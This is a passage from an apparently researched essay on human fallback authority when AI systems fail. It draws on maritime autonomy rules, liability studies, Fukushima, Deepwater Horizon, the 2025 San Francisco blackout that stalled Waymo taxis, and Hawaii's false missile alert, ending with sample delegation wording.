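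Article 26 of the EU AI Act can also make an AI system unavailable. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. This is sensible when a tool is giving wrong answers without warning. But the Act doesn't specify who then makes the tool's decisions, or how soon that person must be ready. A dispatch centre could comply with the law by switching off a faulty tool at its busiest hour, even if nobody was prepared to do the tool's work.

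The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity fills part of this gap by requiring many energy companies, hospitals and other important organisations to plan for business continuity, backups and crisis management. This should make a fallback more likely to exist, but each organisation still decides who ranks the calls or reads the scans.

### A human master for every autonomous ship

The rules for autonomous ships go further and name the person in charge. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) provides that a ship should have a human master in every mode of operation, and that the master should have the means to intervene. The master can work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. An incoming master should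 have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Until then, a human master is always required only if a ship's flag state, the country that registers it, requires one under this code or other law, though the older conventions assume that a ship has a master.

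The code sets out a staged response to the loss of an automated system. A ship can keep operating if one function fails but the ship as a whole remains within its approved limits. If it leaves those limits, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined and assessed for risk, and alert its crew and remote operators. If the fallback state isn't enough, the company's contingency plan takes effect. During an emergency alarm, the master and other designated people should be able to take control until the emergency ends. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

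This account is much fuller than the AI Act's, but it has a weakness when the connection breaks. Suppose a ship with nobody aboard loses its link to land and enters a fallback state in which it holds its position. Two hours later the wind rises and the ship begins to drift towards a ferry route. The code makes the master responsible "at all times", but the master can't see the ship's cameras or send it a command. Under the code the ship should have backup connections, and it should be able to drop anchor by itself. If these fail or don't suit the conditions, the outcome depends on how well the company wrote its contingency plan. Baidu's stopped taxis in Wuhan had much the same problem.

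In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar da Luz uses the term "capability gap" for cases where a person has operational responsibility without enough information, time, authority or means to exercise it. He argues that naming a human master is important but can't secure human control by itself. He wants the trial period IMO plans before the mandatory code to include degraded connections, transfers of command between centres and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He suggests that near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than uneventful voyages. That seems right, because a ship can complete hundreds of routine trips without anyone learning whether the override works when the master needs it.

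A shared failure could widen the gap. The code allows for centres that operate several ships. Under its manning rules, each ship should have only one master at a time, but there is no maximum number of ships per master. If one person commands four ships and the centre loses its network, all four may need attention in the same few minutes. National authorities can limit the number of ships per master when they approve a centre's staffing plan. They should probably base that limit on the worst hour, when every ship is in trouble, because a limit based on an average hour would allow far fewer masters.

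### Protection for people who decide in good faith

A person who is permitted to break a rule in an emergency may still be punished for it afterwards, because a regulator may conclude that there was no emergency or that the person went further than necessary. NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* records a 5–0 vote in 1982 for the proposal to create the agency's emergency power, along with Commissioner Roberts's view that the agency should carefully consider the circumstances before taking any enforcement action over a departure. His view is reassuring but gives operators no immunity.

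Protection from lawsuits is also uneven. "Good Samaritan" laws in the United States mainly cover people who volunteer help and often exclude staff doing their jobs. Many American courts consider a sudden emergency when judging whether someone acted reasonably, but usually not if that person's own negligence created it. A hospital that had ignored repeated warnings about an unreliable AI tool would therefore struggle to use the outage as a defense, though the doctor on duty at the time would have a better case.

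Fear of blame can delay a decision even when the law would protect it. On the crude megawatt count for the 2003 blackout, cutting 1,500 MW to save 61,800 MW was worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%. Suppose an operator expects five times as much blame for each megawatt of a deliberate cut as for each megawatt of a blackout that seems to happen by itself. An operator who weighed only blame would wait until the chance reached

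5 × 1,500 / 61,800 ≈ 12%.

The factor of five is invented, but any factor above one delays the cut. A written promise of protection can bring the threshold back down only if operators know about it and believe it.

### Can a professional be at fault for working without AI?

Malpractice law generally compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague in the same circumstances. That comparison could change as AI tools become normal. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argued that once machines diagnose better than people, the law may come to treat a refusal to use them as negligence. They saw a benefit in this, but warned that hospitals might then rely on the machines so heavily that human doctors lost the ability to check them.

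Losing a tool in an outage is different from choosing to ignore a working one, because a reasonable colleague wouldn't have the tool either. Its absence is part of the circumstances in which the doctor is judged. The doctor could still be at fault for a decision that was poor by the standards of unaided practice, or for failing to use an available alternative, such as phoning a radiologist at another hospital or transferring the patient.

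The organisation may be more exposed to liability than the doctor. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American shipping case from 1932, two tugs were towing coal barges along the East Coast when a storm sank the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but the tugs had no working receivers. Although few tug companies supplied them at the time, the court held the owner liable for failing to equip the tugs. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By analogy, a court could find a hospital negligent for having no fallback for an AI tool it depended on, even if everyone on duty did their best. No court is bound to extend a case about radios to AI, but a lawyer could easily make the argument.

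Experiments give some idea of how jurors might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a patient was harmed. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Physicians who rejected non-standard advice, and so gave standard care, got no similar benefit.

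*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the situation in an outage because it included a group without AI. American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682), then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In some versions an AI tool had found the problem, in others the tool had missed it too, and in the control version there was no AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

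| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the problem the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |

Ignoring a correct warning clearly made the radiologist look worse. It made little difference whether the radiologist worked without AI or had a tool that also missed the problem. In the brain-bleed case, the gap was about six percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 130 people in each group.

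This is mildly encouraging for someone who has to decide during an outage, since participants didn't seem to punish the absence of AI. But the control story didn't mention AI. Jurors might react differently if the patient's lawyer told them the hospital had an AI tool that was down for three hours and would probably have found the bleed. An experiment could test this by adding one more version of the story. The participants also read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another.

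### Blame for failures that nobody on duty could control

Critics object that human oversight can turn people into scapegoats. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the legal and moral blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it, while the company that designed it stays protected. A remote master whose connection has failed would fit this description, as would a doctor who has four minutes to do the work of a tool that the hospital has used for every scan in the past three years.

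The radiology experiment gives the objection some support. When both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, participants didn't blame the radiologist significantly less than when there was no AI.

One reply is that someone still has to decide. If nobody is answerable for an urgent decision, people may avoid making it or make it carelessly, and the patient or passenger may be harmed. Removing the human role would also leave a service with only its automatic safe state, which wasn't enough in Wuhan. Services should therefore still name a responsible person, but blame that person only for what they could know and do at the time. The organisation should answer for choosing the tool, staffing the shift and preparing the fallback, and the supplier for defects in the product.

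Dividing blame this way depends on good records. The autonomous ship code recommends keeping operating data for at least 30 days, and the AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A lawsuit may begin a year or more after the event. By then, an organisation that kept records only for these minimum periods would have deleted them. An AI system that was down may also have logged nothing about the decision a person made without it. As soon as the emergency allows, the person who decides should write down when the tool failed, what information was still available and which other options they considered. The organisation should keep that note for as long as anyone can sue.

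## Choosing between local staff, senior command and automatic fallback

Law or custom already gives emergency authority to the pilot, the ship's master and the senior reactor operator. A hospital or taxi company planning for the loss of an AI system usually has to choose for itself. It can give authority to a qualified person on the spot, a senior commander or a remote expert, or it can rely on an automatic safe state or a second AI system. Most sensible plans use several of these, so the hard part is deciding which comes first and when to switch to the next.

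### What each candidate offers

A qualified person on the spot usually decides fastest because nobody has to describe the situation to them. A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, and a firefighter can see which car is blocking the road. They also know which equipment still works. But they see only part of the emergency, so a nurse on one ward can't tell that a patient upstairs needs the last intensive-care bed more than the nurse's own patient does.

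A senior commander can make that comparison, move staff between sites and overrule a department that refuses to help. But someone has to find the commander and explain the situation, and a hurried explanation may leave out an important detail.

A remote expert may know more about the problem than local staff or senior command. One stroke specialist on a video link can cover ten small hospitals that couldn't each employ one, and a specialist 500 kilometres away is unlikely to be caught in the same flood. But the arrangement depends on a working connection, and if all ten hospitals lose the same AI tool at once, they will all call the same specialist.

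An automatic safe state doesn't need anyone to notice the failure or answer a phone, so it suits emergencies in which harm develops in seconds. Of these options, only a second AI system can keep a service running at full speed when the first was making thousands of decisions an hour.

### Weighing delay against error

The choice between local staff and a senior commander is largely a trade between speed and accuracy. A simple model puts both on one scale:

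expected loss = delay cost per minute × minutes taken + probability of error × cost of an error.

In an invented example, local staff take 2 minutes to decide and are wrong 15% of the time, while a senior commander takes 12 minutes and is wrong 8% of the time. A wrong decision causes 100 units of harm, and each minute of delay adds *c* units. The expected harm is then 2*c* + 15 if local staff decide and 12*c* + 8 if the commander does. These are equal when 10*c* = 7, so local staff should decide if each minute of delay adds more than 0.7 units of harm.

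| Delay cost per minute | Loss if local staff decide | Loss if a senior decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 44 |

The threshold is the difference in expected harm from errors divided by the difference in decision time, so it rises with the stakes. If an error causes 1,000 units of harm, local staff should decide only when delay causes more than 7 units a minute. High stakes alone don't justify letting the nearest person decide, because they make mistakes more harmful as well as delay.

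The model leaves out the chance that nobody can reach the senior. If that happens one time in four, and local staff try for five minutes before deciding themselves, asking for the senior takes 10.75 minutes on average and has an expected error cost of 9.75. The threshold then falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

The calculation also treats every decision as final. If local staff act after two minutes and the senior reviews their decision later, some mistakes can be undone. Suppose the review catches 7 of the 15 mistakes in every hundred decisions, and undoing a mistake prevents half its harm. The expected harm from local staff's mistakes then drops from 15 to 11.5, and the threshold halves to 0.35. This favours letting local staff start reversible actions, such as sending an ambulance that a supervisor can redirect, while keeping a higher threshold for irreversible ones, such as amputation.

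Harm rarely grows at a steady rate. A patient in cardiac arrest loses most of the chance of survival within about ten minutes, so a 12-minute wait could remove nearly all of it, and two further minutes would add little harm. The error rates are the hardest numbers to obtain. Few services know how often their staff would be wrong without the AI system, because the staff seldom work without it.

### Letting decisions move to the expert

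Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, offers a way to avoid a fixed choice between ranks. It began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with studies of flight operations on American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The research concerns people working with the technology of that time, not modern AI.

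An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, were surprised by how flexible the daily work was. Roberts, Stout and Halpern, in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (1994), observed two nuclear-powered carriers and found that even men at the lowest levels could make important decisions, and that the way crews made decisions changed often. According to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, decisions generally follow the hierarchy in routine work but move in an emergency to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank.

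In the model's terms, this is meant to combine the senior's low error rate with the local worker's speed. It works only if the experts are nearby and others will accept their decisions. The organisations in the research put a lot of resources into both. They trained continuously, partly so that colleagues would trust one another, and the carriers had twenty kinds of communication device. Managers still watched operational decisions and stepped in when they saw something about to go wrong, much like the senior who reviews a decision after local staff have acted.

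*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) makes deference to expertise one of five principles for many kinds of organisation, including banks and car makers. The evidence for applying it so widely is weak. The book describes the original three organisations as "best of their class", and Roberts acknowledges that most of this research picks organisations because they seem reliable. That makes it hard to know whether other organisations deferred to expertise in the same way and still had accidents. Roberts adds that the early work examined only parts of larger organisations, that researchers still don't agree on what counts as high reliability, and that the label has become a marketing term.

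People also have to recognise the expert. Weick and Sutcliffe's chapter *Deference to Expertise* opens by quoting a remark that snake oil salesmen and radiologists both meet the minimum test of expertise, which is that somebody believes in them. During an AI outage, colleagues may turn to whoever was best at using the tool, though that person may be no better than anyone else at working without it.

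Even a trained crew can stop questioning its commander. In 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, attributes the collision partly to two crew members who didn't question their commanding officer, though their jobs required it. By its account, the boat went from high to low reliability within hours.

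### Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima Daiichi

Two disasters test these ideas. Neither involved AI, but in both cases people had to act quickly after losing systems they relied on.

On the night of 20 April 2010, gas from a BP oil well exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's investigation, published in 2011, found that command of the rig was split between two people. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the master was in charge while it was moving between locations or in an emergency. After the explosions both conditions applied, and authority didn't pass promptly to the master. He asked the installation manager for permission to activate the emergency disconnect system, which should have sealed the well and released the rig.

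A subsea supervisor, a specialist in the seabed equipment, was at the control panel. He knew the system better than the master did, so the decision could have passed to him. According to the timeline in BP's own investigation, he pressed the button about seven minutes after the first explosion. The panel indicated that the system had activated, but the rig stayed connected, probably because the explosions had already damaged the control lines. A clearer command structure might have saved a few minutes, but there is no good evidence that it would have saved the rig.

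Local expertise had also failed earlier in the evening. The drilling crew had the authority to act and were the nearest experts, but they had never practised for a blowout on that scale. When mud and gas began rising from the well, they sent the flow through a separator on board, and it soon overwhelmed the equipment. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded in 2011 that sending the flow overboard might have prevented or delayed the explosion, and that the crew hadn't been properly trained for such an emergency.

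At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, senior command had a wider view but nearly made things worse. On 12 March 2011, a day after a tsunami had knocked out the plant's power, workers ran short of fresh water to cool reactor 1 and began pumping in seawater at 19:04. According to the December 2011 interim report of the Japanese government's investigation committee, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, phoned from the prime minister's office about 20 minutes later and told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because the prime minister hadn't approved. TEPCO's headquarters agreed with the executive. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give, then announced a halt loudly enough for headquarters to hear, and the pumping continued.

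The model assumes that senior commanders make fewer errors than local staff, but Yoshida's superiors knew less about the reactor than he did and were waiting for political approval. Deferring to them would have added delay without improving the decision. Yoshida's decision was sound given what he knew, but it may have achieved little, because the fuel had begun to melt the previous evening and TEPCO later found that some of the water from the fire engines had leaked into other pipes before reaching the reactors. The outcome is therefore weaker evidence for local authority than it first appears.

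The same committee criticised a local decision at reactor 3. At 02:42 the next morning, control-room operators shut down an emergency cooling pump because they feared it would break. They planned to switch to a weaker pump that could work only after they had lowered the reactor's pressure, but the valves needed to lower it wouldn't open. Yoshida's emergency team didn't learn of the shutdown for about an hour, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. The operators may have been right to worry about the pump, but someone with a wider view could have told them to make sure the replacement would work first.

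Both disasters support giving local experts the power to act, provided they have practised the task and tell their superiors what they are doing. Yoshida's secrecy was useful that evening, but an organisation's plan cannot depend on managers having to deceive headquarters.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m., peaked about two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits in place for the answer. There are about 70 of these assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

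The arrangement worked for several hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed down. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, that 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

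Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that Waymo had initially withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. The total should be interpreted carefully because it includes stops in ordinary traffic. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually, and Waymo said in its filing that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

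The stalled cars soon got in the way of emergency crews, according to the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking the road and had to move it before other crews could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met another stalled Waymo. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. It repeated the message five minutes later, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

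Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including much of one call that lasted 53 minutes. They were also answering about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. SFMTA cautions that the city's records weren't designed to measure the cars' effects, which are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The three fire department incidents are better evidence than the totals because each has a location, times and a particular car in the way.

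### A backlog that outlasts the surge

A modest shortage of remote assistants can lead to long waits. Suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 40. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. At 40 answers a minute, a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another hour to clear. A similar backlog may explain why the city received most of its reports about stalled cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The real situation could have been worse than this calculation suggests, because stalled cars can trap others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a company may need to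 free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately.

Sorting the queue by urgency would help the most urgent cases without extra staff. If one request in 50 comes from a car blocking an emergency vehicle, that is 1.2 requests a minute, or about 3% of the assistants' capacity, so they could answer these within seconds. The wait for everyone else would rise from 15 minutes to about 15 and a half. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a similar triage system.

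### Who could order the cars to move

City officials had authority over the emergency scenes but little control over the driverless cars. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct a car that is in their way with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step except the hand signals needs someone at the company to respond.

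When the hotline failed, Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo himself. At 5:46 p.m. he texted its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the car holding up a fire engine on its way to Grant Avenue. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes five texts over three hours, some giving the locations of stalled cars. Mawakana answered the first reports with a thumbs-up, and at 8:24 p.m., after they had also spoken by phone, she wrote that all the locations were clear. Using senior command in place of the hotline got the company's attention, but it left the one official who should have had the widest view of the city reporting individual cars. Lurie had also had to text Waymo during an incident in June 2025.

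Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, California now lets local officials order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply. Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Remote assistants must also be able to follow instructions from emergency crews.

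These rules settle who may give the order and shorten the time it takes to deliver it, but they can't guarantee that the car will move. A company can send its instruction within two minutes to a car that is stuck behind three others. The 4 July traffic jam still stranded dozens of Waymos three days after the 30-second rule took effect, and crews had to tow some of them (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because cars had stopped on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

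### When stopping is safe

Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where their software had low confidence, because waiting seemed safer than crossing. That is probably right for one car on an otherwise normal evening, but when hundreds of cars stopped during a blackout, they endangered other people.

Automatic load shedding is a better example of a safe state. When power stations can't meet demand, the frequency of the grid's alternating current falls, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid may collapse. Relays at substations measure the frequency and cut off selected groups of customers within a fraction of a second when it drops below a set limit. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes full automation for this kind of task because people are physically too slow to stop a cascade of electrical failures. Engineers still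 exercise human authority, but they do so months earlier, when they choose the limits and decide which customers to protect.

A safe state can protect one piece of equipment while endangering the system around it. In the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line because heavy load and low voltage resembled a short circuit, and the line's load shifted onto neighbouring lines. At Fukushima, reactor 1 had an emergency condenser that could cool it without pumps. When the control power failed, the condenser's valves closed automatically, because the designers wanted them to shut if a pipe broke. The government's committee found that the plant's emergency team and TEPCO headquarters went on believing that the condenser was working. Because they didn't know the cooling had stopped, nobody hurried to replace it.

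| Automatic response | What it prevents | What can still get worse |
|---|---|---|
| The grid disconnects some customers | Collapse of the whole grid | Conditions for those customers, especially anyone on medical equipment |
| A reactor stops its chain reaction | A runaway rise in power | Heat left in the fuel, which needs cooling for days |
| A driverless car parks at the kerb | A collision | Very little, unless a passenger needs help |
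| A driverless car halts in a junction | A misjudged crossing | Traffic, including ambulances and other driverless cars |

Stopping is safe if the danger then stays constant or shrinks without further help, which is true for a car at the kerb but not for one in a junction. Engineers call the resting state of a driverless car its "minimal risk condition", and Smith has long argued that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, which still needs a human ready to take over. California now requires companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how the cars come to a controlled stop if they can't reach one.

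If an automatic fallback is safe only for a limited time, it needs a deadline and a person to take over. For example, designers could program a driverless car to wait in a junction for one minute, then pull over if it can or send an alarm to someone with the power to move it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a similar combination of automatic and human control. Automation would handle the first moments, a person would approve the steps that restore service, and people would take command in a crisis nobody had expected. Their proposal is conceptual, and they acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement too.

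### Would a second AI system be better than a person?

By contrast, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the traffic jams during the blackout could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without the human check. "At a certain point, we're going to have to trust in robotics," he said. On this view, a human fallback is the weaker choice when the AI is capable, because people are slow, few in number and not obviously more accurate.

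The delay and error model partly supports Riggs. Suppose a remote check cuts the chance of a serious mistake at a dark junction from 0.1% to 0.01%, and such a mistake does 1,000 units of harm. Each check then prevents 0.9 units of harm on average. If a stationary car does one unit of harm a minute, the check is worth a wait of up to 54 seconds. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile, but a 15-minute one does far more harm than it prevents. Whether Riggs is right about real cars depends largely on how often an assistant stops one from making a mistake. Waymo has moved in his direction. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's product director told the March hearing it can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request help at dark signals.

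That addresses one kind of emergency. The flooded streets in November were a different kind, as an earthquake would be. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes the autonomous-vehicle expert Philip Koopman, who regards an earthquake as the real test, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator. Cummings argues that remote staff exist for the moments when the automated system doesn't respond as it should, and that the government should require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

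A service could also use a second AI system as its fallback. If each minute of delay counts as 3 units of loss and each error as 100, a system that takes six seconds and is wrong 5% of the time has an expected loss of 5.3 units, compared with 21 for the local staff in the earlier example.

The usual objection is that the backup may fail for the same reason as the first system. Suppose it has the same fault with probability *q*, and that the fault makes it wrong 60% of the time. Its expected loss is then 5.3 + 55*q*, which exceeds 21 only if *q* is above about 29%. When harm is growing quickly, the backup is therefore the better choice even with a substantial risk of shared failure.

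The size of *q* depends on why the first system failed. If a fire destroyed its servers, a backup from another company in another region will probably be sound, though the overlapping outages of September 2026 are a reason to check what the two systems have in common. If it was giving wrong answers because a laboratory had changed its units, a backup that reads the same data will almost certainly be wrong too. A reasonable rule would be to switch to the backup after a plain outage, but after silent degradation to give the decision to a person who can examine the patient or the road directly. Staff who don't know the cause should assume silent degradation until they have checked a few of the backup's answers by hand.

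The same cause can also make both an AI system and its human backup fail. In San Francisco, the blackout that confused the cars also overloaded the remote assistants. It cut power at some of Waymo's facilities too, which had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. for that reason. Smith points out that if the mobile networks had also failed, no assistant could have reached any car. A human fallback protects a service only if the people involved can still see the situation and act on it when the AI system is unavailable. A driverless fleet probably needs some people on the streets who can move a car without a connection.

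## Confirming who is in charge when the moment comes

A service can decide months ahead that a ward doctor or a street crew will take over if an AI system fails. When it does fail, the doctor or crew has to know that they now have authority, and the people around them have to accept it. Confirming this takes minutes, but skipping it can leave nobody in charge, or two people giving different orders.

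### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned people across the state, through their phones, televisions and radios, of an incoming ballistic missile. The case didn't involve AI, and the alert network worked as designed, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same network. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reconstructed the morning's events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

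The false missile alert began with a misunderstanding at a shift change. The night supervisor told the arriving day supervisor about a missile drill planned for the changeover. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, and so wasn't in place to supervise when it started at 8:05 a.m. The recording that opened the drill included the words "this is not a drill". One of the three warning officers on duty apparently believed it and sent the live alert at 8:07. The software required the officer to confirm the alert, but didn't require a second person to approve it.

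By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that the alert was false. Nobody needed more facts to issue a correction, but it didn't go out for another 36 minutes. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but didn't recall the messages already on people's phones or send an all-clear. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* quotes a state investigation's finding that the officer told to cancel the alert "just sat there and didn't respond", so a colleague had to take over the computer.

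Staff then phoned county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public clogged the agency's lines. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later, and said he couldn't do so sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. At 8:27 staff met to discuss sending a correction over the alert network. At 8:30 they reached the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs that network, and within 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed on which type of message to use. An official logged in at 8:31 to write the correction, which went out at 8:45. Twenty minutes had passed before the meeting, the meeting and the call took about four, and preparing and sending the message took 14.

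Hawaii had been able to retract its own alerts without FEMA's approval since 2012, according to McAvoy and Jones (2018) in *FEMA says Hawaii didn’t need approval to retract missile alert*. Vern Miyagi, the administrator of the state's emergency management agency, told reporters that staff had believed they needed to discuss the retraction with FEMA first, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. But staff later told federal inspectors that they knew they didn't need permission and only wanted advice on the message type, because the original alert had been so serious, according to DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018). One official's first written account, though, described "getting authorization" from FEMA, and FEMA asked him to amend it.

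Whichever account is right, the agency had no procedure for a false alert and no correction ready to send. Miyagi said a prepared script would have prevented the delay. A script would probably have saved most of the last 14 minutes, but perhaps not the first 20, when nobody seems to have had the specific job of correcting the alert over the same network.

The agency has since written a correction template and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that a second sign-off would have stopped the false alert, since only one officer had misunderstood the drill. Two officers should also validate any correction, because a mistaken all-clear during a real attack could kill people. The second officer should already be in the room, or the check will bring back part of the delay.

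### What a written delegation contains

A delegation of authority is a written grant of specified powers to a named role, with limits and conditions for use. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which applies to US federal agencies, requires delegations to set out:

- the powers and any exceptions to them
- whether the holder may pass them on
- what starts and ends them, and how long they last
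- how people will learn that they have taken effect

Agencies should usually name a position rather than a person, so that the document still applies after someone resigns. They may have to name individuals for powers that depend on training or a certificate. Taking over from an AI system may well be one of these powers, because some people with the right title can no longer do the system's work unaided.

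Under 42 CFR 482.15, American hospitals that treat patients under the federal Medicare and Medicaid programmes must include delegations of authority and succession plans in their emergency plans. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021) reproduces the rule with the government's guidance. At a minimum, the hospital should authorise a qualified person in writing to act when its administrator is absent. It may list roles by title, but then whoever fills the role during an inspection should be able to describe what they would do in an emergency. A hospital could also ask whoever fills the role to describe this at the start of every night shift.

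The guidance deals mainly with absent people. When an AI triage tool (one that sorts emergency patients by urgency) fails, the administrator may be present, but the hospital lacks someone authorised to rank the patients in the waiting room. A hospital could name a successor for every manager and still have nobody authorised to do this. The invented sample below covers this gap.

| Part | Sample wording |
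|---|---|
| Role | The senior emergency physician on duty becomes triage lead. |
| Trigger | A member of staff declares the triage tool unusable, or the tool produces no ranking for five minutes. |
| Powers | Rank all waiting patients. Move patients between emergency beds. Call in two extra nurses. Let nurses start the treatments that the tool's alerts normally permit, using the criteria on the paper form. |
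| Limits | The triage lead may not close the department to ambulances, cancel surgery or return the tool to service alone, and may pass the role only to the next available person on the list. |
| End | The role ends when a technician and a user both confirm that the tool works, or after eight hours unless the medical director extends it. |
| Succession | 1. Intensive care physician on duty. 2. Emergency physician on call at home. 3. Senior emergency physician at the partner hospital, by radio. |
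| Notice | Announce the change over the loudspeaker, tell ambulance control and write the time in the triage log. |

Every successor is a physician because a separate federal rule, 42 CFR 482.55, requires a qualified member of the medical staff to supervise emergency services. The eight-hour limit ensures that a senior manager reviews the temporary arrangement before it becomes the normal way to run the department. Health systems that already design an AI tool's off switch before launch, as Bruce reported, could write this page at the same time.

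### Whether anyone on the list will answer

The succession row contains an order of succession, a ranked list of who takes over when the holder can't be reached. FEMA requires at least three successor positions on each list and, where possible, someone far enough away to escape the same disaster.

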